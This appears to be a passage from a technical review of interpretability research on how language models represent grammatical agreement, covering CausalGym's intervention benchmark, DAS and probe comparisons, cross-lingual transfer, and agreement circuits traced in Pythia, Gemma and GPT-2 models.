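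Bondielli and colleagues' results don't distinguish between these explanations, because they used one autoencoder per layer and didn't edit any latents. Their held-out sentences also share many words with the sentences used to select the groups. Testing on words that were absent from the selection sentences would show whether the 34 noun latents respond to nouns in general or only to particular sets of nouns. The next step would be to edit a whole group at once while keeping the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* gives the formula h′ = h + D(z′ − z), where h is the original activation, D the decoder, and z and z′ the latents before and after the edit. The formula uses only the difference between z and z′, so reconstruction errors can't be mistaken for an effect of the category.

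## Ranking methods by intervening on minimal pairs

Editing a latent to see whether the verb changes is one case of a test that applies to any direction in activation space. Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and simple averages all yield directions that may represent a property such as number. An experimenter can test a direction by swapping the activations' values along it between the two sentences of a minimal pair. If the model relies on the direction, giving "The author near the senators" the value from "The authors near the senators" should make "are" more likely. This test is stricter than decoding, which can succeed even if the direction has no influence on the verb.

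Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, turned this test into a benchmark that several later studies reuse.

### The swap and its score

Call the sentence that the experimenter changes the base, b, and the other sentence the source, s. Let f(b) and f(s) be their activation vectors at the same layer and the matching word, and let a be a direction of length 1. The swap replaces f(b) with

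f*(b, s) = f(b) + (f(s) · a − f(b) · a) a.

The term f(b) · a measures how far the base activation extends along a. The swap replaces this value with the source's and leaves the part of the activation orthogonal to a unchanged. The model then continues its computation from the edited activation.

If y_b is the verb that suits the base ("is") and y_s the verb that suits the source ("are"), the score is the log odds-ratio

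log [ p(y_b | b) / p(y_s | b) × p*(y_s | b, s) / p*(y_b | b, s) ],

where p gives the model's ordinary probabilities and p* its probabilities after the swap. Suppose "is" starts at 0.4 and "are" at 0.1, and the swap reverses them. The score is then log(4 × 4) = log 16, or about 2.8. A swap with no effect scores 0.

The score has no upper limit, and it can be high even if the intervention doesn't change which verb is more likely. If the probability of "is" stays at 0.8 while that of "are" rises from 0.001 to 0.1, the score is log 100, or about 4.6, although the model still gives "is" the higher probability.

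### Twenty-nine tasks and seven methods

Arora and colleagues adapted 28 of their 29 tasks from SyntaxGym, a collection of grammatical tests for language models, and added one on the gender of pronouns. They needed pairs in which both sentences are grammatical, which ruled out BLiMP. They turned each test into a template and mixed words from different examples to generate many pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the property under test, and any distractor is the same in both.

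| Group | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 | The [guard/guards] behind the managers [is/are] |
| Licensing, where one word permits another | 7 | [No/The] consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown [any/some] |
| Garden paths, which invite a wrong parse | 6 | As the criminal [slept/shot] the woman [was/for] |
| Main or subordinate clause | 4 | [While the/The] lawyers lost the plans [they/.] |
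| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | I know [that/what] the uncle grabbed [him/.] |

The researchers compared seven ways of choosing the direction a:

- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction that makes the swap work best.
- A linear probe's weights supply the direction.
- Difference in means subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other.
- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) adjusts this difference for how much the activations vary within each class.
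- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the activations vary most, without using labels.
- K-means sorts the activations into two clusters, also without labels, and joins their centres.
- A random direction provides the baseline.

DAS starts from a random direction and performs the swap on training pairs. It then adjusts the direction a by gradient descent to minimize −Σ log p*(y_s | b, s), while the model's weights stay fixed. Of the seven methods, only DAS uses the model's output to choose the direction.

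Each task had 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs, counting each pair of sentences once in each direction. Arora and colleagues ran every method on nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at every layer and in every region of the sentence. For each layer they kept the best region's score, then averaged these scores over layers. They did this because information about the subject has to pass through the residual stream somewhere at every layer to reach the verb.

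These are the results for the model with a billion parameters, Pythia-1B. The last row, a comparison from the paper's appendix, replaces the entire activation vector with the source's:

| Direction | All 29 tasks | Agreement across a distractor | One garden-path task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 5.81 | 22.09 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.78 | 2.08 |
| Difference in means | 3.17 | 3.86 | 1.82 |
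| K-means | 2.13 | 0.40 | 1.82 |
| PCA | 2.07 | 0.36 | 1.81 |
| LDA | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Whole vector | 4.23 | 4.91 | 3.20 |

DAS ranked first, the probe second and difference in means third in all nine models. The agreement results are good evidence that grammatical number has a simple representation, because one direction from an ordinary probe had almost the same effect as replacing the whole vector.

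LDA is designed to separate classes, but intervening along its direction barely outperformed intervening along a random one, so a method suited to decoding can still be poor at intervention. This is probably because LDA favours directions in which each class varies little. The two classes may differ only slightly along such a direction, so the swap hardly changes the activation.

Tuning also affects the scores. In Pythia-70M, penalizing large probe weights raised the probe's average from 1.72 to 2.70, and a higher learning rate raised the DAS average from 5.57 to 7.55.

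### How one direction can outdo the whole vector

A score of 10.74 means that DAS typically changed the odds between the two continuations by a factor of about 46,000. Replacing the whole vector changed them by a factor of about 70, even though this inserts everything the model would have computed at that site for the source sentence. DAS must therefore produce effects that the site's natural contents don't.

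As a simplified example, suppose that activations have two coordinates, that only the second affects the verb, and that each unit of it adds 1 to the log-odds of "are". If the source activation differs from the base by (4.8, 1.4), replacing the whole vector adds 1.4 to the log-odds.

Suppose we swap only the component along a = (0.6, 0.8). The source is farther along this direction than the base by 0.6 × 4.8 + 0.8 × 1.4 = 4, so the swap adds 4a = (2.4, 3.2) to the base. The log-odds rise by 3.2, more than twice the effect of the full replacement. This happens because the swap converts a difference in the first coordinate, which doesn't affect the log-odds, into a change in the second, which does.

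The DAS objective doesn't penalize this, and some of the results are hard to explain otherwise. One task tests whether the model predicts "ever" after "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" and "never" when the sentence begins with "The" instead. Pythia-14M was right only 38% of the time, worse than chance, and replacing the whole vector scored 0.10. The model's predictions barely differed between the two sentences, so there was almost nothing for a mechanism to explain, but DAS scored 5.50.

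### Arbitrary labels

To measure how well DAS can do when the continuations are grammatically arbitrary, Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes. They kept the sentences but replaced the correct continuations with "dog" and "give". In the gender task, "dog" replaced "he" and "give" replaced "she". Selectivity is again the score on the real task minus the score on the control task, averaged over layers in the same way.

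| Direction | Score, Pythia-1B | Selectivity, Pythia-1B | Selectivity, Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.85 |

The correction reversed the ranking of DAS and the probe in every model with at least 160 million parameters. In the three smaller models, DAS still scored higher, by at most 0.46. Arora and colleagues conclude that DAS's access to the model's outputs during training explains much of its advantage.

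But the probe's selectivity in Pythia-1B is higher than its original score. The amount subtracted must therefore have been negative, meaning that the probe's swaps pushed "dog" and "give" in the wrong direction. The two words are apparently not arbitrary in every task. One task uses sentences like "What the young man [did/ate] was [make/for]". Since "What the young man did was give" is also good English, a swap that changes the grammar should change the probability of "give" too. On this task, the probe's original score was 5.59 and its selectivity was 11.38.

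Capping the probe's selectivity on each task at the probe's original score lowers its average in Pythia-1B to about 3.5, almost level with DAS. The evidence that DAS loses its large lead is therefore stronger than the evidence that the probe beats it. The most selective method also isn't necessarily the one that gives the most precise explanation. Replacing the whole vector doesn't identify any direction, yet its selectivity was 4.29, higher than that of any single direction.

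*Causal Drawbridges* (2026) uses DAS to study syntactic islands, phrases that a question word can't easily move out of. For its control, it instead trains a second intervention on the same pairs with the labels flipped. This avoids the problem with words like "dog", because the flipped labels are still plausible continuations. However, it tests whether DAS can reverse a grammatical contrast rather than whether it can create an unrelated one.

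### Mechanisms that form in stages

Pythia's developers saved copies of the models throughout training, so Arora and colleagues could also study how a mechanism develops. They applied DAS to Pythia-1B on two tasks and recorded the positions in the sentence where swaps had an effect.

One task involved negative polarity items, words such as "any" that normally need a negation. A model should predict "any" after "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" but "some" if the sentence begins with "The". At training step 1,000, swaps changed the model's prediction mainly at the first word and the main verb. By step 2,000, the auxiliary "has" had become important in the middle layers, and by step 3,000, the word "that" had become important too. In the finished model, the information appeared at "that" in early layers, at "has" in middle layers and at "landed" in later ones.

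The other task concerned filler-gap dependencies, in which a question word leaves a gap later in the sentence. The sentence should end after "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of", but if "that" replaces "who", it needs another word, such as "him". At step 2,000, swaps worked at "who" or "that", at the following "the" and at the final word. The main verb became part of the mechanism only after step 10,000.

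In both cases, the model seems to have learned to move information directly to the end of the sentence before it learned to pass it through intermediate positions. Arora and colleagues describe the changes as discrete stages, though they studied only two tasks in one model. The locations DAS identified are more trustworthy than the size of its scores, because the probe's directions had their largest effects in mostly the same places.

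### Directions that work in other languages

Arbitrary labels test what DAS can fit, but researchers can also test whether a direction works on data unavailable during fitting. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tests directions learned in one language by using them for swaps in another. For example, a swap along a direction learned from "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are" might also change the model's prediction in Italian from "è" to "sono", even though the training pairs contained no Italian.

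They used four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters and 15 languages in all. They tested number agreement in 12 languages, gender agreement of pronouns in 13, and filler-gap dependencies in 7. For each language, they trained a one-dimensional DAS direction at every layer and at three positions in the sentence, then measured each direction's effect with the log odds-ratio.

The directions transferred to other languages in all three constructions and all four models, with significantly larger effects than in two controls. One control applied the direction to a different construction, for instance using a number direction on pronoun gender. The other kept the same sentences but measured the effect on unrelated words, such as "dog" and "give" or their translations.

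This random-label control differs from the one in CausalGym. Arora and colleagues trained DAS on the arbitrary words to see how well it could fit them, whereas Boguraev and colleagues trained it on the correct words and only tested on the arbitrary ones. The latter test can show that a direction doesn't disturb every prediction, but not that DAS would have failed to learn a meaningless task. The transfer is better evidence against overfitting, since there is no obvious reason why a direction that depends on a quirk of the English pairs would work in Bulgarian.

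The templates in different languages had similar vocabulary, so the directions might only have linked translations of particular words. To test this, the researchers replaced the verbs with new ones, such as "has" and "have" instead of "is" and "are". Transfer remained significantly above both controls for number agreement, but for filler-gap dependencies it was mostly not significantly above the random-label control.

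Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. Boguraev and colleagues used a standard database to measure typological distance, the difference between two languages' syntactic properties. They fitted a regression that also accounted for the model and the two languages. A one-standard-deviation increase in distance lowered the score by 0.32 to 1.04, and the effect was significant at all nine positions they tested. Belonging to the same language family mattered less consistently.

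This pattern fits a shared grammatical mechanism, but languages with similar syntax also tended to share more tokens and more words of common origin. The study had too few languages to separate these influences. Some transfer occurred between languages with different scripts, so shared tokens can't be the whole explanation.

Some languages acted as hubs, meaning that directions transferred well to and from them. A language's typological centrality correlated with its strength as a hub at 0.59 for number, 0.85 for gender and 0.75 for filler-gap dependencies. The amount of training data correlated with hub strength weakly for number and filler-gap dependencies (0.23 and 0.20) but strongly for gender (0.72). Each comparison covered only 7 to 13 languages, so Boguraev and colleagues call these correlations suggestive.

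Another test of new material used nouns that a model learned only after the researchers had found the directions. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) reports that the swaps generally still worked on these nouns, whether the model had learned their number from text or from images. DAS scored highest on familiar nouns, as in CausalGym.

### Grammar in later benchmarks

The largest later benchmark of this kind is *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). It tests whether methods can locate a variable from a proposed algorithm inside a model. Its tasks are arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, facts about cities, and completing sentences with a recipient's name. None of them tests agreement or another syntactic rule.

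Their main measure also differs from the log odds-ratio. It counts how often the model's output after a swap matches the output of the proposed algorithm after the same swap. In the task about cities, which resembles the causal editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, half of the swaps should change the answer and half should leave it alone. These were the average results across layers for the continent variable in Gemma-2-2B:

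| What the researchers swapped | Matching outputs |
|---|---|
| A subspace learned by DAS | 75% |
| Selected neurons | 66% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder latents | 64% |
| The whole vector | 48% |

DAS performed best overall, which Mueller and colleagues call "not surprising" because it is the only method that learns its features with supervision from the proposed algorithm. Sparse autoencoder latents were no better than the model's own neurons. But when the researchers looked for a variable that carries the one in addition, DAS matched only 31% of outputs in Gemma, which is chance level. Even a method trained to succeed can fail on a measure that also checks where the output should stay the same.

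*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear functions substantially improved the scores for locating variables in a later round of competition on the same benchmark. More flexible methods can also fit more arbitrary mappings, so these gains need the same kind of control as gains from DAS.

CausalGym didn't include sparse autoencoders, so the evidence on them for grammar comes from separate studies. Solinsky and Pakhomov score plural latents relative to a real change of number, so their scores aren't comparable with CausalGym's. Comparisons among autoencoders are also difficult, because the outcome can change once researchers control the strength of each intervention, as *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) shows.

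### Control over the output

A newer method makes it especially clear what an output-based score rewards. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, dispense with a probe and follow the gradient of the model's preference for the desired verb. At the last layer, where the model multiplies the activation h by one weight vector w for each token, a step of size α is simply

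h → h + α(w_are − w_is).

This raises the score of "are" relative to "is" by α‖w_are − w_is‖², which is always positive. It would work on a model with no representation of number, because the direction comes from the two words, not from any sentence. Khorasani and colleagues report more reliable results than earlier methods on CausalGym and another agreement dataset. Their measure combines success in changing the target property with success in preserving others, so a high score is evidence of precise control, but it provides little evidence of how the model normally chooses its verb.

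One remedy is to compare a swap's effect with that of the natural change it should imitate. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) treats a component as sufficient for agreement if swapping its activation has roughly the same effect as replacing the singular subject with its plural. By this standard, an effect far larger than that of a real plural is a warning sign.

A swap can produce an effect of the right size in the wrong way, through what Sutter and colleagues call spurious pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often DAS uses such pathways by planting hidden ones in four pretrained models. Each pathway contained units that stayed off for every test prompt, because their thresholds were slightly above the highest input those prompts produced. The models' ordinary behaviour was therefore unchanged, but a swap could push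 the activations far enough to switch the units on. Liu and Chen then disabled the pathway and repeated the swap to measure how much the pathway had contributed.

They trained DAS on the altered models and counted the successful swaps in which the hidden pathway supplied more than half of the preference for the new answer. The ranges cover three ways of building the pathway:

| Model | Pronoun gender | Subject-verb agreement |
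|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

Liu and Chen suggest that DAS relied less on the pathways for agreement in GPT-2 because the natural signal for number is strong there. They also corrected the gender results in that model by penalizing DAS for producing unusual activations in later layers. This reduced the share of successes that depended mainly on the pathway from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the swaps still succeeded in 87 to 89% of cases.

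Planted pathways show that DAS will use a shortcut if one exists, but they don't show that ordinary models contain one. To look for natural shortcuts, Liu and Chen repeated successful swaps in unmodified models while keeping the activity of later neurons within its normal range for the same answer. At most 0.8% of the successes from standard methods, including DAS, depended heavily on activity outside that range. The exception was a version of DAS that could not use the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on agreement depended on activity outside the normal range.

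The low figure for standard methods is reassuring about swaps that flip the answer, but the check can miss nearly all false successes in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal. In the models with planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80 to 94% of those in which individual neurons left their normal ranges.

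## Agreement circuits traced in pretrained models

Swapping one direction tests one step of a computation, whereas a circuit analysis tries to trace every step from the subject to the verb. Grammar and the design of a transformer tell us in advance some of what it should find. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that follows the subject rule has to:

1. register at "keys" that the subject is plural,
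2. carry this information to "cabinet", where the model predicts the next word, without confusing it with the number of "cabinet",
3. use it to make "are" more likely than "is".

The second step requires at least one attention head, so finding one is no surprise. We can't predict how many components take part, whether the same ones handle other kinds of sentence, or whether they do anything besides agreement.

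### Early causal studies

In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues first traced agreement to individual units in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. They found signs that the networks processed nearby and distant subjects differently.

Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021) extended the question to transformers in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They ran a model on a prompt such as "The mother behind the cars" while setting one neuron to the value it has when the subject is "mothers". They measured the relative change in the ratio of the wrong verb form's probability to the right one's. If the ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the neuron's effect is 2. They averaged the effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer for several sentence structures.

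The effects followed two patterns in GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, another left-to-right model. When the verb came directly after the subject, the effects grew towards the last layer. When anything came between them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the upper-middle layers and fell to zero at the last layer. XLNet, a model trained on reordered sentences, showed the second pattern in both cases. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two agreement mechanisms and XLNet has one.

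The models' design may be enough to explain this if the edited neurons were at the subject, as the fall to zero suggests. When the subject is the last word before the verb, the model predicts the verb from the subject's position, so neurons there can affect the verb in every layer. When other words intervene, attention first has to move the subject's number to the last word before the verb, so a change at the subject in the last layer comes too late to affect the prediction. The two patterns would then appear even if the same components handled both cases. XLNet predicts each word from a separate placeholder position, so it has to move the number even when the subject is next to the verb.

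The evidence from neurons is mixed. In one layer of GPT-2 Medium, grammatically similar structures shared more of their top neurons, but the researchers had chosen the layer that best fit this pattern. In XLNet, the structures shared fewer neurons than would be expected if they relied on a single mechanism.

### A number signal in English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced a more complete circuit for subject-verb agreement in Google's Gemma 2B. They took sentences from CausalGym that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and copied activations from one version into the other. In early layers, copying activations at the subject changed the verb the model predicted. From layer 13 onwards, copying them at the final word had this effect. Attention head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect of any head.

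The head's output varied mainly along one direction, which separated singular subjects from plural ones. One neuron in the same layer's MLP activated positively after plural subjects, promoting "are" and "were", and negatively after singular subjects, promoting "is" and "has". Together, the subject position, the head and the neuron account for all three steps.

The same head and neuron were important in Spanish. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the direction they had found in English to the head's output, the model switched to plural verbs after singular Spanish subjects, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same. Because they had tuned the strength of the edit on separate examples, the result shows that the direction can control the Spanish verb, but it doesn't show how much of the model's normal preference depends on it. They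 found similar heads in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, though in Gemma 2 2B the edit completely reversed the preference only for plural subjects.

The most influential head attended broadly to the sentence, while a less influential one in layer 17 focused on the subject. Anyone choosing a head from attention maps would have picked the less influential one. The broad head may have collected the subject's number from other words, since "that" and the verb after it had received information about the subject by the middle layers. Another head in layer 17 favoured the wrong verb, which the grammar gives no reason to expect.

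### Circuits of latents and circuits of neurons

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for smaller units than heads. They built agreement circuits from sparse autoencoder latents in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with fewer than 250 latents and other nodes in each. Their benchmark has four kinds of sentence, which begin like these:

- "The parents"
- "The athlete that the managers", where the next verb agrees with "managers"
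- "The athlete that the managers like", where it agrees with "athlete"
- "The secretaries near the cars"

They judged a circuit by its faithfulness. Let m be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one. Then

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)],

where m(circuit) is the value when every unit outside the circuit is replaced with its average activation, and m(nothing) is the value when every unit is. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's units replaced and the others left intact, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If m is 4 for the model, 0 for nothing, 3.6 for the circuit and 0.4 without it, the two scores are 0.9 and 0.1.

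In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark with Llama-3.1-8B to test many researchers' assumption that neurons would need much larger circuits than latents. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, which mixes the values of all its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

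A better ranking method, relevance patching (RelP), closed the remaining gap between neurons and latents. RelP freezes the model's nonlinear operations at their current values, then multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the slope of m with respect to that neuron. With this ranking, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, so latents had no real advantage in sparsity. Neurons also need no extra training and introduce no reconstruction error.

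These scores depend only on the verb, so they don't establish which neurons register the subject's number and which select the verb. A circuit made only of MLP neurons also leaves out how information about number moves from the subject to the verb, because attention heads move it, and they keep working normally whichever neurons the researchers remove. When Arora and colleagues also selected connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections for a faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

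### Necessity and sufficiency

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of agreement in a pretrained model in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They followed Pythia-1B and ten Pythia-410M models with different random seeds through training. They used 400 pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors" to find the circuit's components, and evaluated the results on 192 new pairs.

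Their measures start from the agreement gap G, the average of

log [p(verb that suits the original subject) / p(verb that suits the opposite number)].

In the fully trained Pythia-1B, G is 3.48, so the correct verb is typically about 32 times as likely as the incorrect one. When the subject changes number, G becomes −3.48. From these values, they calculate

necessity = (G − G after ablation) / G

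sufficiency = (G − G after swapping) / (G − G with the other subject).

Ablation here replaces the components' activations with their averages, and swapping takes them from the other sentence of the pair. For the final circuit in Pythia-1B, ablation reduced the gap to 0.76 and swapping moved it to −2.29:

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%.

After the swap, the previously incorrect verb was about ten times as likely as the originally correct one. The rest of the model is still running, so sufficiency in this sense doesn't mean the circuit could produce agreement alone.

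### Stable behaviour and changing components

Yao and colleagues counted a sentence pair as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both. Up to step 512 of training, every model scored below 2% because it preferred singular verbs regardless of the subject. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, the median accuracy of the Pythia-410M models was 96.9%, and Pythia-1B's was 99.0%. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 91.7% and 94.8%.

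The components continued to change. The researchers ranked the neurons at the subject with RelP and counted how many they needed for at least 50% necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1B, the count fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 42 at step 8,000 and 31 at the end of training. In one Pythia-410M model, it fell from 462 to 6. These counts depend on the ranking, so a smaller set might have been enough in each case, but the count also fell with a different version of the ranking.

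The head that carried the number changed too. These are the scores of the three main heads in Pythia-1B, taking the lower of necessity and sufficiency:

| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | 3.5% or less |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
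| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The final head has the same layer and number as the one in Gemma 2B, but this is a coincidence, since the models are unrelated.

Many of the neurons stayed in use but began to act through a different head. To find which head a neuron acted through, Yao and colleagues swapped its activation twice, the second time preventing the change from passing through a particular head. Any effect that disappeared must have depended on that head. Early in training, the neurons mostly acted through head 7 in layer 15, and by the end they mostly acted through the head in layer 13.

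The source of the number information also changed during training. The early heads took it almost entirely from the subject. By the end of training, the head in layer 13 also took it from the preposition, with an effect about half as large as the subject's. So Pythia-1B uses both routes that grammar allows, a direct one from the subject and an indirect one through a word in between. CausalGym's experiments on other constructions in the same model had also found that direct routes appeared before indirect ones.

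The leading head varied considerably with the random seed. At the end of training, the leading heads of the ten Pythia-410M models were spread over layers 16 to 23, the last layer, and their scores ranged from 32.4% to 87.6%. In six of the models, a different head had led at step 2,000.

The clearest evidence that a model's mechanism can change without harming its behaviour comes from a Pythia-410M model whose training was briefly unstable. At step 50,000, the model needed 12 subject neurons to reach the 50% threshold. By the end of training it needed 30, which included none of the original 12, although the instability hadn't harmed its agreement. A description of the earlier neurons would have been wrong about the final model, and testing its verb agreement wouldn't have revealed the error.

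Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that the algorithms behind several Pythia circuits stay the same during training while the components change. These results agree with that if the algorithm is described only as registering, carrying and selecting. In a more detailed description, taking the number from the preposition as well as the subject is a change in the algorithm.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

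Yao and colleagues reduced the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-1B to 18 neurons and the head in layer 13. Ten of the neurons act at the subject, and the other eight act at the final word, after the head. The small circuit has about one in 6,000 of the neurons in the MLPs they considered at these two positions. Replacing all of those MLPs together with the head gave 83% necessity and 88% sufficiency, only 5 points more than the small circuit. When they instead replaced all the neurons outside the small circuit with activations from sentences of the opposite grammatical number, the gap stayed at 3.54.

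The ten neurons at the subject are plural detectors, although the selection did not exclude neurons for singular nouns. The researchers measured their activity on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 words of other kinds. One neuron averaged 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on the other words. These results support Solinsky and Pakhomov's view that Pythia marks plurals and leaves singulars unmarked, and they don't depend on an autoencoder.

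Of the eight neurons at the final word, three favour the correct verb, one after plural subjects and two after singular ones. The other five work against it, and ablating all five widened the agreement gap by 24.7%. The three steps don't require these five neurons, but Yao and colleagues kept them because they wanted to describe the model's mechanism rather than build the best possible one.

They also used DAS to localize the head's contribution to a single direction. Ablating this direction gave 71% necessity, compared with 67% for the whole head. Ablating everything else in the head's output gave −4.5%, so the rest of the output contributed almost nothing. CausalGym reported high DAS scores without checking the remaining activation in this way.

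The researchers report choosing parts of this circuit by hand. They picked the head after inspecting their earlier results, and added some neurons found with DAS to those ranked highly by RelP. From these 21 candidates, they removed the three that mattered least. They also left out the preposition and the weaker head in layer 15, though both carry some of the number signal.

A more important omission from the circuit is the first MLP at the subject. The researchers excluded it because ablating it worsened the model's predictions so much, and they suggest that it may construct the number information. If so, the circuit covers well how the model carries number information and selects the verb form, but only partly how it registers the subject's number.

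### New sentences and the adverb

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using sentences with a preposition, so sentences with other structures can test whether it describes agreement in general.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
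| Relative clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing in between | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked with new subjects (82% sufficiency), new verbs (85%) and an opening phrase such as "At the office" (85%). The 80 Wikipedia sentences are a better test of vocabulary than of structure, because almost all consist of "The", a noun, a preposition and another noun phrase, like the sentences used to find the circuit.

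The result did not hold when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency fell to 42%, and the gap after the swap was still 0.56, so the model continued to prefer the original verb. The model itself handled these sentences well, with an agreement gap of 3.70, slightly larger than without the adverb. Finlayson and colleagues had also found that adverbs strengthen GPT-2's preference for the correct verb. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the final word may work only after noun phrases, in which case other neurons, which they haven't looked for, would have to select the verb after an adverb.

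These results make it hard to say whether a model has one agreement mechanism or several. Pythia-1B handles relative clauses and prepositions through mostly the same pathway, while an adverb seems to change the last part of that pathway. Sentences with nothing between subject and verb are a partial exception. Circuit activations taken from them achieved only 59% sufficiency in sentences with a preposition, compared with 97% and 95% for activations from the two kinds of relative clause. Activations from sentences with a preposition achieved 85% in sentences with nothing between subject and verb. The structures evidently share parts of the mechanism, so it is more useful to ask which steps two structures share than to count mechanisms.

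### A null result in GPT-2 Medium

A method can also fail to find a circuit in a model that gets agreement right. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, start with a variable that a network might compute, such as the subject's number. They then search a single attention or MLP block for a small set of neurons whose combined output is similar for all singular subjects and different for plural ones. The search selects which neurons to keep without changing the weights.

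Circuit probing was first tested on small networks trained on arithmetic. One network learned to compute a² + b modulo 113, which doesn't require computing b². Linear probes still identified b² with 100% accuracy, because it can be worked out from b. Circuit probing reached 54.9%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that circuit probing is less prone than ordinary probing to report variables a network doesn't use.

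In the same experiment, ablating the neurons selected for b² destroyed the network's performance, even though they didn't compute b². Damage after ablation therefore shows that some of the ablated parts matter, but not that they do what their label suggests.

Lepori and colleagues found a circuit for the subject's number in the layer 6 attention block of GPT-2 Small. Ablating it made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", including in sentences with two distractors, whereas ablating random sets of the same size didn't. In GPT-2 Medium, they found a circuit for reflexive pronouns such as "themselves" but none for verb agreement.

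GPT-2 Medium does make verbs agree with their subjects. In Finlayson and colleagues' tests, it tended to prefer the correct verb more strongly than any other GPT-2 model when a distractor came between subject and verb. Ablating part of one block has little effect, most likely because the model spreads the work over several. Some Pythia-410M models also spread the work out, since even their leading head accounts for only about a third of the agreement gap. Lepori and colleagues caution that their method can't show that a model doesn't perform a computation.

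Even in GPT-2 Small, studies disagree about where agreement happens. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) found the most influential head in layer 11, using prompts such as "Alice" and "Alice and Bob". A search that added one head at a time stopped at 12 heads for singular names. For plural subjects it reached 23, and that circuit was only 53% accurate, compared with the model's 88%. Africa warns against drawing conclusions from such failures, because the search can miss heads that are useful only in combination. The two studies also differ in their sentences and units, so the disagreement doesn't show that either location is wrong.

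### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can be necessary and sufficient for agreement without being specific to it. For example, ablating the first MLP in Pythia-1B would damage agreement, but only because it would damage almost everything the model does.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how common this problem is in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks are addition, Boolean logic, completing a sentence with a recipient's name, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of science questions. None of them tests agreement. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consists of the units selected in at least half of the examples.

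Consistency is the average share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, Li and Subramani compared the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit with the average accuracy lost by ablating the other tasks' circuits. If a model loses 40 points on addition without the addition circuit and 35 without another task's circuit, the specificity gap is 5 points. They ranked units with both RelP and EAP-IG, a method that averages slopes between two inputs.

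| Units | Ranking | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
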